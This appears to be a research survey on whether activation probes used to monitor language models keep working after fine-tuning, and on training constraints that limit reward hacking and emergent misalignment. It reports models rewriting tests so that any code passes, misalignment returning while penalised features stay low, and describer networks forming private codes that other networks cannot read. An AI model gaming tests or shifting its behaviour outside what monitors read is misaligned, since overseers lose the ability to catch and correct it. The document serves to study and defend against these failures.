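Suppose two classes have the activations (9.95, 1, 0) and (9.95, −1, 0), and a probe with w = (0, 1, 0) tells them apart. Training changes the activations to (9.95, 0, 1) and (9.95, 0, −1). The cosine between each old activation and its new version is 0.99, because the large first entry hasn't changed. But the direction that separates the classes has turned by 90 degrees. The old probe now scores both classes 0, while a refitted probe with w = (0, 0, 1) separates them.

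A high average similarity mostly reflects what all the texts have in common. A concept that accounts for a small part of each activation can move to any other direction without affecting the average much. Some similarity measures are even less informative here because they compare only the distances or angles between examples, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated.

Training can turn the direction between two classes' average activations without changing a probe's average scores. Suppose the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe's weight vector is w = (1, 0). If training moves the averages to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the direction between them turns by 45 degrees, but the old probe's average scores are still 1 and −1 because both averages moved at right angles to w.

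Something like this probably happened in Tsatsos's main experiment. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, one distilled and one trained by its developer to follow instructions. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, about as far as the control directions. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

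After a rotation of θ, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model, assuming that only the rotation weakened it and that both classes form round clouds of equal size. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. This is consistent with part of the rotation being in directions the probes ignore. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it comes from only four models.

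### How often a frozen probe stops working

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan made 2,520 comparisons between a frozen probe's performance before and after a routine update, using two open models, four kinds of probe and six layers. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trained matrices to its existing weights.

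Quantisation lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons. The LoRA variants did so in 43% to 54%, and in about one in seven they left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70. None of these updates trained the model against a probe, so a similar drop after fine-tuning is weak evidence of evasion.

The damage depended heavily on the concept. The table covers all the updates together.

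| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms, points | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | −0.005 | −3.3 | 7.9% |

The probes for high-stakes situations lost little AUROC but had the largest median drop in the share of cases they caught at a strict threshold. The most stable probes used XSTest, the prompt set on which Tsatsos's probes also held up well, so Tsatsos's results may partly reflect an unusually robust concept. However, Tsatsos got similar results on a second set of prompts, where the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

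### Moving a probe to the new model

A developer can often repair a frozen probe without any labels. The method uses pairs of activations, one from the old model and one from the new model on the same text, to fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant vector c:

h_old ≈ A h_new + c

Applying the old probe to the mapped activation gives

w·(A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

The result is a linear readout of the new model, with weights Aᵀw and a new constant. If the map is good, this readout gives each text roughly the score it had before training.

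Duan tried this kind of realignment on 216 probes. 105 did not need repair, and the other 111 all passed after realignment. Passing required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the typical repair recovered much more. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on correctly matched activations.

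Realignment can also hide a real improvement. Suppose training makes a model more honest and lowers its activations along w by 4 on every text used to fit the map. The best map adds the 4 back, so the realigned probe gives the same deception scores as before training. Developers can reduce this risk by fitting the map to texts unrelated to the behaviour. They also need enough data to determine the map. If each activation vector has 4,096 entries, each row of an unrestricted map has 4,097 unknowns, so fitting it requires at least 4,097 pairs of activations.

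### Information that has moved and information that is lost

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes probes that fail because the information has moved from probes that fail because it is gone. In small language models, probes that matched a model at one point in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 more steps, in all three runs. Probes transferred between separately trained models also failed, in all six pairs. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the original performance in all nine cases.

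Dingeto then restricted the map in three of these cases to see what kind of change had occurred. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Correcting the activations in only one or four dimensions recovered almost none of it, while correcting them in 16 to 64 dimensions recovered nearly all of it. Training had therefore also stretched or mixed directions, so the rotation argument about reward-only training covers only part of what happens in practice.

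By contrast, when Dingeto trained a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from written descriptions, even refitted probes lost accuracy. This happened at every strength of the training, although the model predicted text as well as before. Linear probes could have missed information in a nonlinear form or at another token, so the evidence does not establish Dingeto's conclusion that the information was gone.

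A similar loss occurred after a different kind of training. Dingeto's own method, RECAP, keeps chosen facts about the text readable from a model's activations by training linear heads to predict them while the model trains. In Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, new probes for chosen words reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then removed the heads and continued ordinary training.

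| Steps after removing the heads | AUROC of new probes for the chosen words | AUROC of new probes in a model trained without RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983–0.992 | 0.768–0.796 |
| 250 | 0.827–0.849 | 0.769–0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.789–0.812 | 0.770–0.793 |

Dingeto refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so drift cannot explain the decline. Probes for words that RECAP had never covered stayed at about 0.80. The extra linear readability lasted only while something in training maintained it.

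### Describing activations in words

A change outside a probe's direction could involve anything, but the probe measures only the concept it was built for. Natural-language autoencoders are meant to allow a more open-ended search. One network describes an activation in words, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. A good reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is faithful.

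Dingeto tested a public pair of such networks for Qwen-2.5-7B. The pair's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced specific claims in the descriptions with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of 1,517 replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share may be higher, but the score clearly reflected the general topic more than the details.

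In small models where Dingeto knew the correct facts, the two networks also developed private codes. The describing network used false words that its partner had learned to interpret but that a separately trained partner could not use. A description can still suggest what to look for, but researchers then need to test the suggestion with a probe, or by changing the activation and watching the output.

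### An order of tests

Before running any of these tests, developers need behavioural labels that do not depend on the probe or on the reward used in training. Du and colleagues show how much the choice of label matters. Over a longer training run, accuracy rose from 5% to 40.8% under a grader that required answers in a set format, but only from 30% to 40.8% under one that ignored the format, so most of the apparent gain in mathematical ability came from better formatting.

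With good labels, developers can start with the cheapest test and continue until they have an explanation:

1. Apply the old probe to the new model at the old threshold, and report both its AUROC and the share of bad cases it catches. Use the same texts on both models to measure drift, and the new model's own replies to find out whether the monitor still works in use.
2. Apply a held-out probe for the same concept, fitted to the old model and not used in training. If it still works while the training probe fails, the problem is specific to the direction that training penalised. If both fail, general drift is more likely, and realignment is worth trying.
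3. Refit a linear probe on labelled activations from the new model and test it on new examples.
4. Fit a nonlinear probe, and fit it again with shuffled labels to check that it isn't just memorising its training examples.
5. Change the unseen part of the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

The third and fourth tests also need a text-only classifier as a baseline. In Nabi's study, a classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.991, so the refitted probes' perfect scores are little evidence of what the activations add. Tsatsos's probes outperformed the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on the second set of prompts.

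A developer with hundreds of probes could use Duan's method to decide which to check first. It predicts failures from information available before the update, such as the layer and the spread of the probe's scores. When developers can check only 30% of the probes, it finds up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods do. It was barely better than they were on a model it had not been trained on.

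### Changing only the unseen part

The last test is the only one of the five that can show whether the behaviour depends on directions the probe ignores. Replacing the whole unseen part would be uninformative, because it contains 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions and therefore nearly everything the model represents about the text. A narrower test starts with Δ, the difference between the average activations in deceptive and honest replies, and removes its component along w:

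u = Δ − (w·Δ / w·w) w

The researcher adds a multiple of u to the activations while the model writes honest replies, and subtracts it while the model writes deceptive ones. Because u lies in the probe's null space, this cannot change the probe's score at that layer. If the independent labels show a change in deception, and random null-space vectors of the same length have no such effect, the behaviour depends partly on something the probe does not measure.

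The effect of an edit depends on its size. Du and colleagues added the features that training had strengthened to the original model. At the best strength, accuracy with the required format rose from 5% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. At twice that strength, it fell to zero because the edit had broken the model. Adding random directions produced no comparable peak.

Adding and removing features can also give different results. Removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school maths problems, ignoring format, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training added. Even if adding u alone has no effect, the behaviour may still need u together with something else.

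A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In Dingeto's experiments, probes reliably read the chosen facts, but replacing the activation that contained them hardly changed the model's behaviour.

### Interpreting the results

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Activations moved a lot, but the old probe still agrees with the labels | The movement hardly affects this concept's score | Keep the probe and check its threshold |
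| Old and held-out probes fail, but a realigned or refitted probe works | The information has moved | Replace the probe |
| Linear probes fail, but a nonlinear probe works | The model represents the concept in a form that no linear readout finds | Monitor with the nonlinear probe and look for a linear signal at other layers |
| A probe predicts the behaviour, but changing only the unseen part changes it too | The probe reads one contributor to the behaviour, or something that merely accompanies it | Add a readout for the direction that had the effect |
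| The behaviour has stopped, but a refitted probe still works on old texts | The model can still recognise the behaviour without engaging in it | Keep the probe as a monitor |
| Every probe fails, but the behaviour continues | The signal is at another layer or token, or there are too few examples to find it | Collect more examples and monitor the outputs |

The second pattern is the most common in the experiments so far. In 42 comparisons sampled from Duan's, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, and realignment worked in all of Dingeto's cases of drift. Most of these models had not been trained against a probe, so the figures may be too optimistic for models that have.

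The last pattern is the hardest to resolve, because a failed probe can always mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place, and there are many layers, tokens and kinds of nonlinear probe to try. Developers cannot conclude from those failures that the model is safe, because the labels show that the behaviour is still there.

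## Constraining behaviour that the readout does not cover

Developers who find a specific fault in a readout can often repair it. They can edit a contaminated reward head, update an objective that omits something, realign an old probe with an affine map, or keep refitting a probe during training, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. These repairs don't help with a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. To constrain such behaviour, developers have to restrict what training can change outside the readout, and the available constraints limit different things.

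| Constraint | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| More linear readouts | Movement along K chosen directions | The other d − K directions |
| Penalty on unseen movement | Distance moved in the null space, at one layer, on the training texts | Later layers and other texts |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities on the training prompts | Outputs on other prompts, and activations |
| Penalty on chosen features | Growth of those features | All other features and layers |
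| Restricted weight updates | The directions in which the weights can change | Any behaviour that those directions can produce |

### Adding readouts

Adding readouts improves coverage little unless they measure relevant directions. Even 100 independent readouts of an activation with 4,096 entries leave 3,996 dimensions unconstrained. If developers chose the 100 at random, they would capture on average 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of the squared length of any given movement. A single readout with a cosine of 0.9 to the relevant direction captures 81% of the squared length of a movement in that direction.

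In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's estimated direction from language models reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. Removing random directions reduced it only at the chance level of 1/d. The 66.3% average excludes cases where removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation, including most concepts in two GPT-2 models. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar contrast during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to mortality made a clinical model's predictions worse, while blocking the same number of features related to data artefacts improved them.

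### A penalty on unseen movement

Developers who don't know which directions matter can penalise movement in all the directions that the readout ignores:

penalty = λ |P(h − h₀)|²

Here h₀ is the reference model's activation on the same text, and P is the projection onto the null space. Suppose the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its output changes by at most L for each unit the activation moves. A movement of length e within the null space can then change the output by at most Le.

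For example, let w = (1, 0, 0), h₀ = (2, 1, 0) and h = (2, 1.3, 0.4). The score is 2 for both activations. The unseen movement is (0, 0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25λ. Let the output be the log-odds that the model deceives the user, and let L = 2. The log-odds can then rise by at most 1. If the reference model deceives users 10% of the time, the new model does so at most 23% of the time. With L = 20, the log-odds could rise by 10, and the bound would allow deception in up to 99.96% of cases.

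The size of L is therefore crucial, and nobody can guarantee a small L for ordinary language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter model whose L stayed below 10 throughout training. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the researchers had to let the provable bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A guarantee based on that bound would rule out nothing, although the model's real sensitivity may be far lower.

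The bound also assumes that the later layers stay fixed. If training changes them from f_old to f_new, the total change in output is

[f_new(h) − f_new(h₀)] + [f_new(h₀) − f_old(h₀)]

and the penalty limits only the first bracket. It also applies only to the texts used in training, so the activations on other texts can move further.

The main drawback of the penalty is that it also limits useful learning, which happens in the same directions. Suppose the training task pushes the activation along a null-space direction with a constant strength of 2. The penalty pushes back with strength 2λe, where e is the distance moved, so the movement stops at e = 1/λ. With λ = 2, it stops at 0.5, as in the example, which is only a tenth of the way if learning a new skill requires a movement of 5. Lowering λ to 0.2 allows the full movement, but the log-odds of deception can then rise by 10 even with L =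 2.

The penalty guards against drift and limits the harm from an omission, but it doesn't remove a behaviour that was already there. Because weights are shared, training against a probe can also reduce deception in behaviour the probe doesn't cover, and the penalty would work against this useful side effect.

### Distance from normal answers

The closest published counterpart works on the reward model's side. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector s and tries to discard whatever is irrelevant to people's preferences. During reinforcement learning, they subtract γD from the reward, where

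D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The mean μ and covariance Σ come from answers written before reinforcement learning. D, the Mahalanobis distance, measures movement relative to normal variation. A movement of 1 counts as 10 in a direction whose standard deviation is 0.1, and as 0.2 in a direction whose standard deviation is 5.

Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers. When GPT-4 compared Llama2-7B policies on harmlessness prompts, it preferred the one trained with the distance penalty in 39.2% of cases and the one trained without it in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the rates were closer, at 28.2% and 24.2%. The compression is meant to reduce contamination, while the distance penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the remaining faults. However, Miao and colleagues did not find the same outliers in standard reward models, so developers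 could not simply add the penalty to an existing standard model.

Keeping activations normal does not guarantee good answers either. When Fel and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of Llama, the policy's activations stayed within 3% of their original length. But with longer training, its answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

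### Limiting outputs instead

A KL penalty avoids the problem of L because it acts on the output directly. For any prompt x and any set of answers A,

|π(A|x) − π_ref(A|x)| ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence between the two models' answers to that prompt. If it is 0.02, the share of deceptive answers can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

But training controls only the average KL over sampled prompts, so prompts outside the sample add nothing to it. Prompts that make up 0.1% of the sample and have a KL of 5 add only 0.005 to the average, although the model may answer them completely differently from the reference model.

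*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared a KL penalty with a penalty on the squared distance between activations. The distance penalty covered all tokens at every fifth layer, and it applied to movement in every direction. Because the null space of a single readout is almost the whole activation space, this closely resembles a penalty on only the movement that the readout cannot see.

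They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They also tested whether each method stopped the model from learning two harmless tasks, arithmetic with swapped operators and questions in Faroese.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions, average % | Swapped operators, % correct | Faroese questions, % correct |
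|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated the misalignment but stopped the model from learning that + could mean something else. It did no harm on Faroese, so the harm depends on how far the new task departs from the model's existing behaviour. The distance penalty had almost no effect, probably because the chosen strength was too low. A stronger one might reduce misalignment but might also block learning. These results come from single training runs.

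The method in the last row changes the training data rather than constraining the model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary examples, selected because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This probably worked because the examples covered the kinds of prompts that the narrow datasets left out.

### Constraining chosen features

If developers already know which internal features produce a behaviour, they can constrain only those. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, they looked for features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For a feature whose growth goes with misalignment, the penalty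 during fine-tuning was

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature grows.

Penalising selected features reduced emergent misalignment by 93% across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features reduced misalignment much less, so the choice of features mattered.

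When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, while the penalised features stayed low, which is an example of decoupling. Misalignment returned even when they froze all the layers after layer 20. Restoring the original model's activations at layer 20 removed the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer, in features that the penalty did not cover. A new search there found more features that could control misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

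A constraint can also leave out the layers that matter. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied drift after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, up from 10.0%, although a probe could still identify those requests with 98% accuracy. They penalised squared movement along the direction that separates refusing from complying, but not movement at right angles to it.

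In the 3B model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 reduced movement there to almost zero, but safety did not recover because the movement continued in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought harmful compliance back to 10.0%. In the 7B model, penalizing five layers was enough to reduce harmful compliance from 25.3% to 11.3%. The penalty lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 2.7 points in the 3B model and 4.4 points in the 7B model. The 7B model also used extended reasoning less often, so part of its safety gain came from undoing what the fine-tuning had taught.

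### Restricting the weight updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues restrict the directions in which the weights can change, rather than penalising activations (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). They first train briefly on clean data and find the main directions of the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, they project each update onto the top 1, 5 or 10 of these directions.

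They tested this on maths problems with a planted loophole. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found the loophole within about 50 steps, and its true reward was zero after two epochs. With the restriction, true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. A single direction delayed hacking longest, while five or ten gave the model more room to learn. The results are preliminary, and the method needs clean data that represents the intended task.

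There may be no set of directions that allows only good changes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the weight changes from useful and harmful fine-tuning and finds that they overlap strongly. The clean directions in Deng and colleagues' experiment may have worked because that particular shortcut required a different kind of change.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

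Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the method removes labelled concept directions from the activations while the model is being fine-tuned. For one direction v of length 1, the later layers receive

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The training loss depends on h only through h′, so its gradient with respect to h has no component along v. Putting information along v therefore does not reduce the loss, which makes the method a defence against contamination. If an unwanted concept happens to predict the right answers in the training data, the model has to predict them another way. That way may be just as bad, because every direction except v remains available.

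*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a small test of a related method that sets chosen features to zero. Zeroing them only during generation left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while zeroing them during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Only the second result involved extra training, so the zeroing may not explain the whole difference.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes editing the weight gradients and leaving the concept available to the model, so that useful information is not lost along with it. The method finds the concept's direction without labels, from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces.

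### Discounting suspect attempts

In reinforcement learning, developers can use a concept score to reduce the credit for a suspect answer. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small models programming problems to solve and allowed them to rewrite the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The models first wrote new tests that their own code failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly. They rarely succeeded, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass.

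The reward does not measure whether a solution is legitimate, so Wu and Tang added a readout for it. They found a direction for the concept by averaging the difference in activations within 60 pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts, none of them about programming. Scores along this direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. The direction barely changed during training, and its cosine similarity with the original stayed at or above 0.99.

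For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. The more effective version of the method changes the reward r to

r′ = r(1 − ασ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

This happens before GRPO compares the attempts. A successful hack earns 3.5. If z = 1, its reward falls to 0.94 with α = 1, which is still more than an honest failure earns, and to −1.62 with α = 2. Since σ(z) is above one-half whenever z is positive, α = 2 makes the reward negative for every successful attempt with an above-average score. This could explain why the hack rate in Phi-4-mini was 84.0% with α = 1 but only 24.9% with α = 2.

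| Training method | Hack rate, Phi-4-mini | Hack rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a language model that reads the attempt | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Discount based on the shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The discount also preserved more coding ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of test problems honestly, compared with 1.2% without the intervention and 15.2% when hacking was impossible during training.

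Wu and Tang's description of where they read the score is unclear. They write that they read it at the last token of the prompt, but all 16 attempts share that activation, so every z would be zero. For the discount to work, the score must depend on the attempts.

If all 16 attempts are hacks, the formula does not reduce the reward of those with below-average shortcut scores, so training favours hacks that the readout detects less easily. The method addresses omission but could cause decoupling over a longer run.

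Editing activations during generation was the weakest intervention in this comparison, but other versions may do better. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, vary the edit dynamically instead of adding the same vector everywhere. They report significantly less reward hacking in tasks with tools and long inputs, without a comparable loss of ability. Directions derived from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other domains.

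### A reward model that reads the policy

A reward model normally receives only the policy's text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) proposes R2M, a system in which the reward model also receives the policy's last-layer activations. An attention layer combines these with the reward model's own final activation, and the influence of the policy's activations grows during training. After each policy update, the system retrains the attention layer and the reward head but leaves the rest of the reward model fixed.

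The method targets drift because a reward model trained on earlier answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The table shows how often a judge preferred a Llama-3-8B policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 30.2% |
| Ordinary, with only the head retrained | 31.8% |
| R2M without retraining | 27.4% |
| R2M with noise instead of the policy's activations | 26.4% |
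| R2M | 38.2% |

A Qwen2.5-3B policy improved from 26.0% to 31.2%. The policy's activations helped only after the reward model had learned to use them. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with the other.

The retraining uses no new human judgments. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues treat the highest-reward answer as the better one and the lowest-reward answer as the worse one. If the head already rewards length, the answers it scores highest will tend to be long, and retraining could strengthen the contamination. The design also removes a safeguard, because a change in the policy's activations can now change the reward even if the text stays the same.

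### Keeping the task representation stable

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) applies a KL penalty to the prompt only. The penalty keeps the model's next-token predictions on the prompt close to the reference model's, but does not penalize changes to the answer. In three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%, the rate stayed below 3%, and accuracy was as good or better.

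Two further experiments suggest that the prompt matters because of how the model represents the task. Steering activations on the prompt combined low hacking with high accuracy better than steering them on the answer did. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it.

The method addresses drift in the model's representation of the task, but it does not fix the omission in the reward that lets hacking score well. The penalty also has its own null space, because a middle-layer activation could change without affecting the next prompt token's probabilities and still influence the answer through attention. The low hack rates suggest that training did not produce hacking through such changes in these three tasks.

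### When the output already reveals the hack

Internal readouts add little if a simple check of the output finds the same problem. In one small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a flawed grader that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never exploited this flaw on its own. The researcher then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the problems harder. The hack rate rose from 0 to 100% within about five training steps.

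A linear probe detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected all of them. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning.

The researcher then required several lines of working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the copied answer. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It apparently never wrote a convincing false calculation that ended in the hinted answer, so training could not reinforce one. The experiment used single runs of one very small model, and a larger model might write such calculations.

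The same objection applies to Wu and Tang's experiment, because anyone reading the code can see that it rewrites the tests. They acknowledge that denying the model write access would be simpler than reading its activations. Their method outperformed a language model that read the attempts by 6.7 points for Phi-4-mini and 8.5 for Llama.

Sycophancy is harder to check from the output. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a setting in which a model gives medical advice and earns part of its reward by being sycophantic. String comparison cannot determine whether the model agrees with a patient because the patient is right, so an internal readout could be more useful there than in arithmetic.
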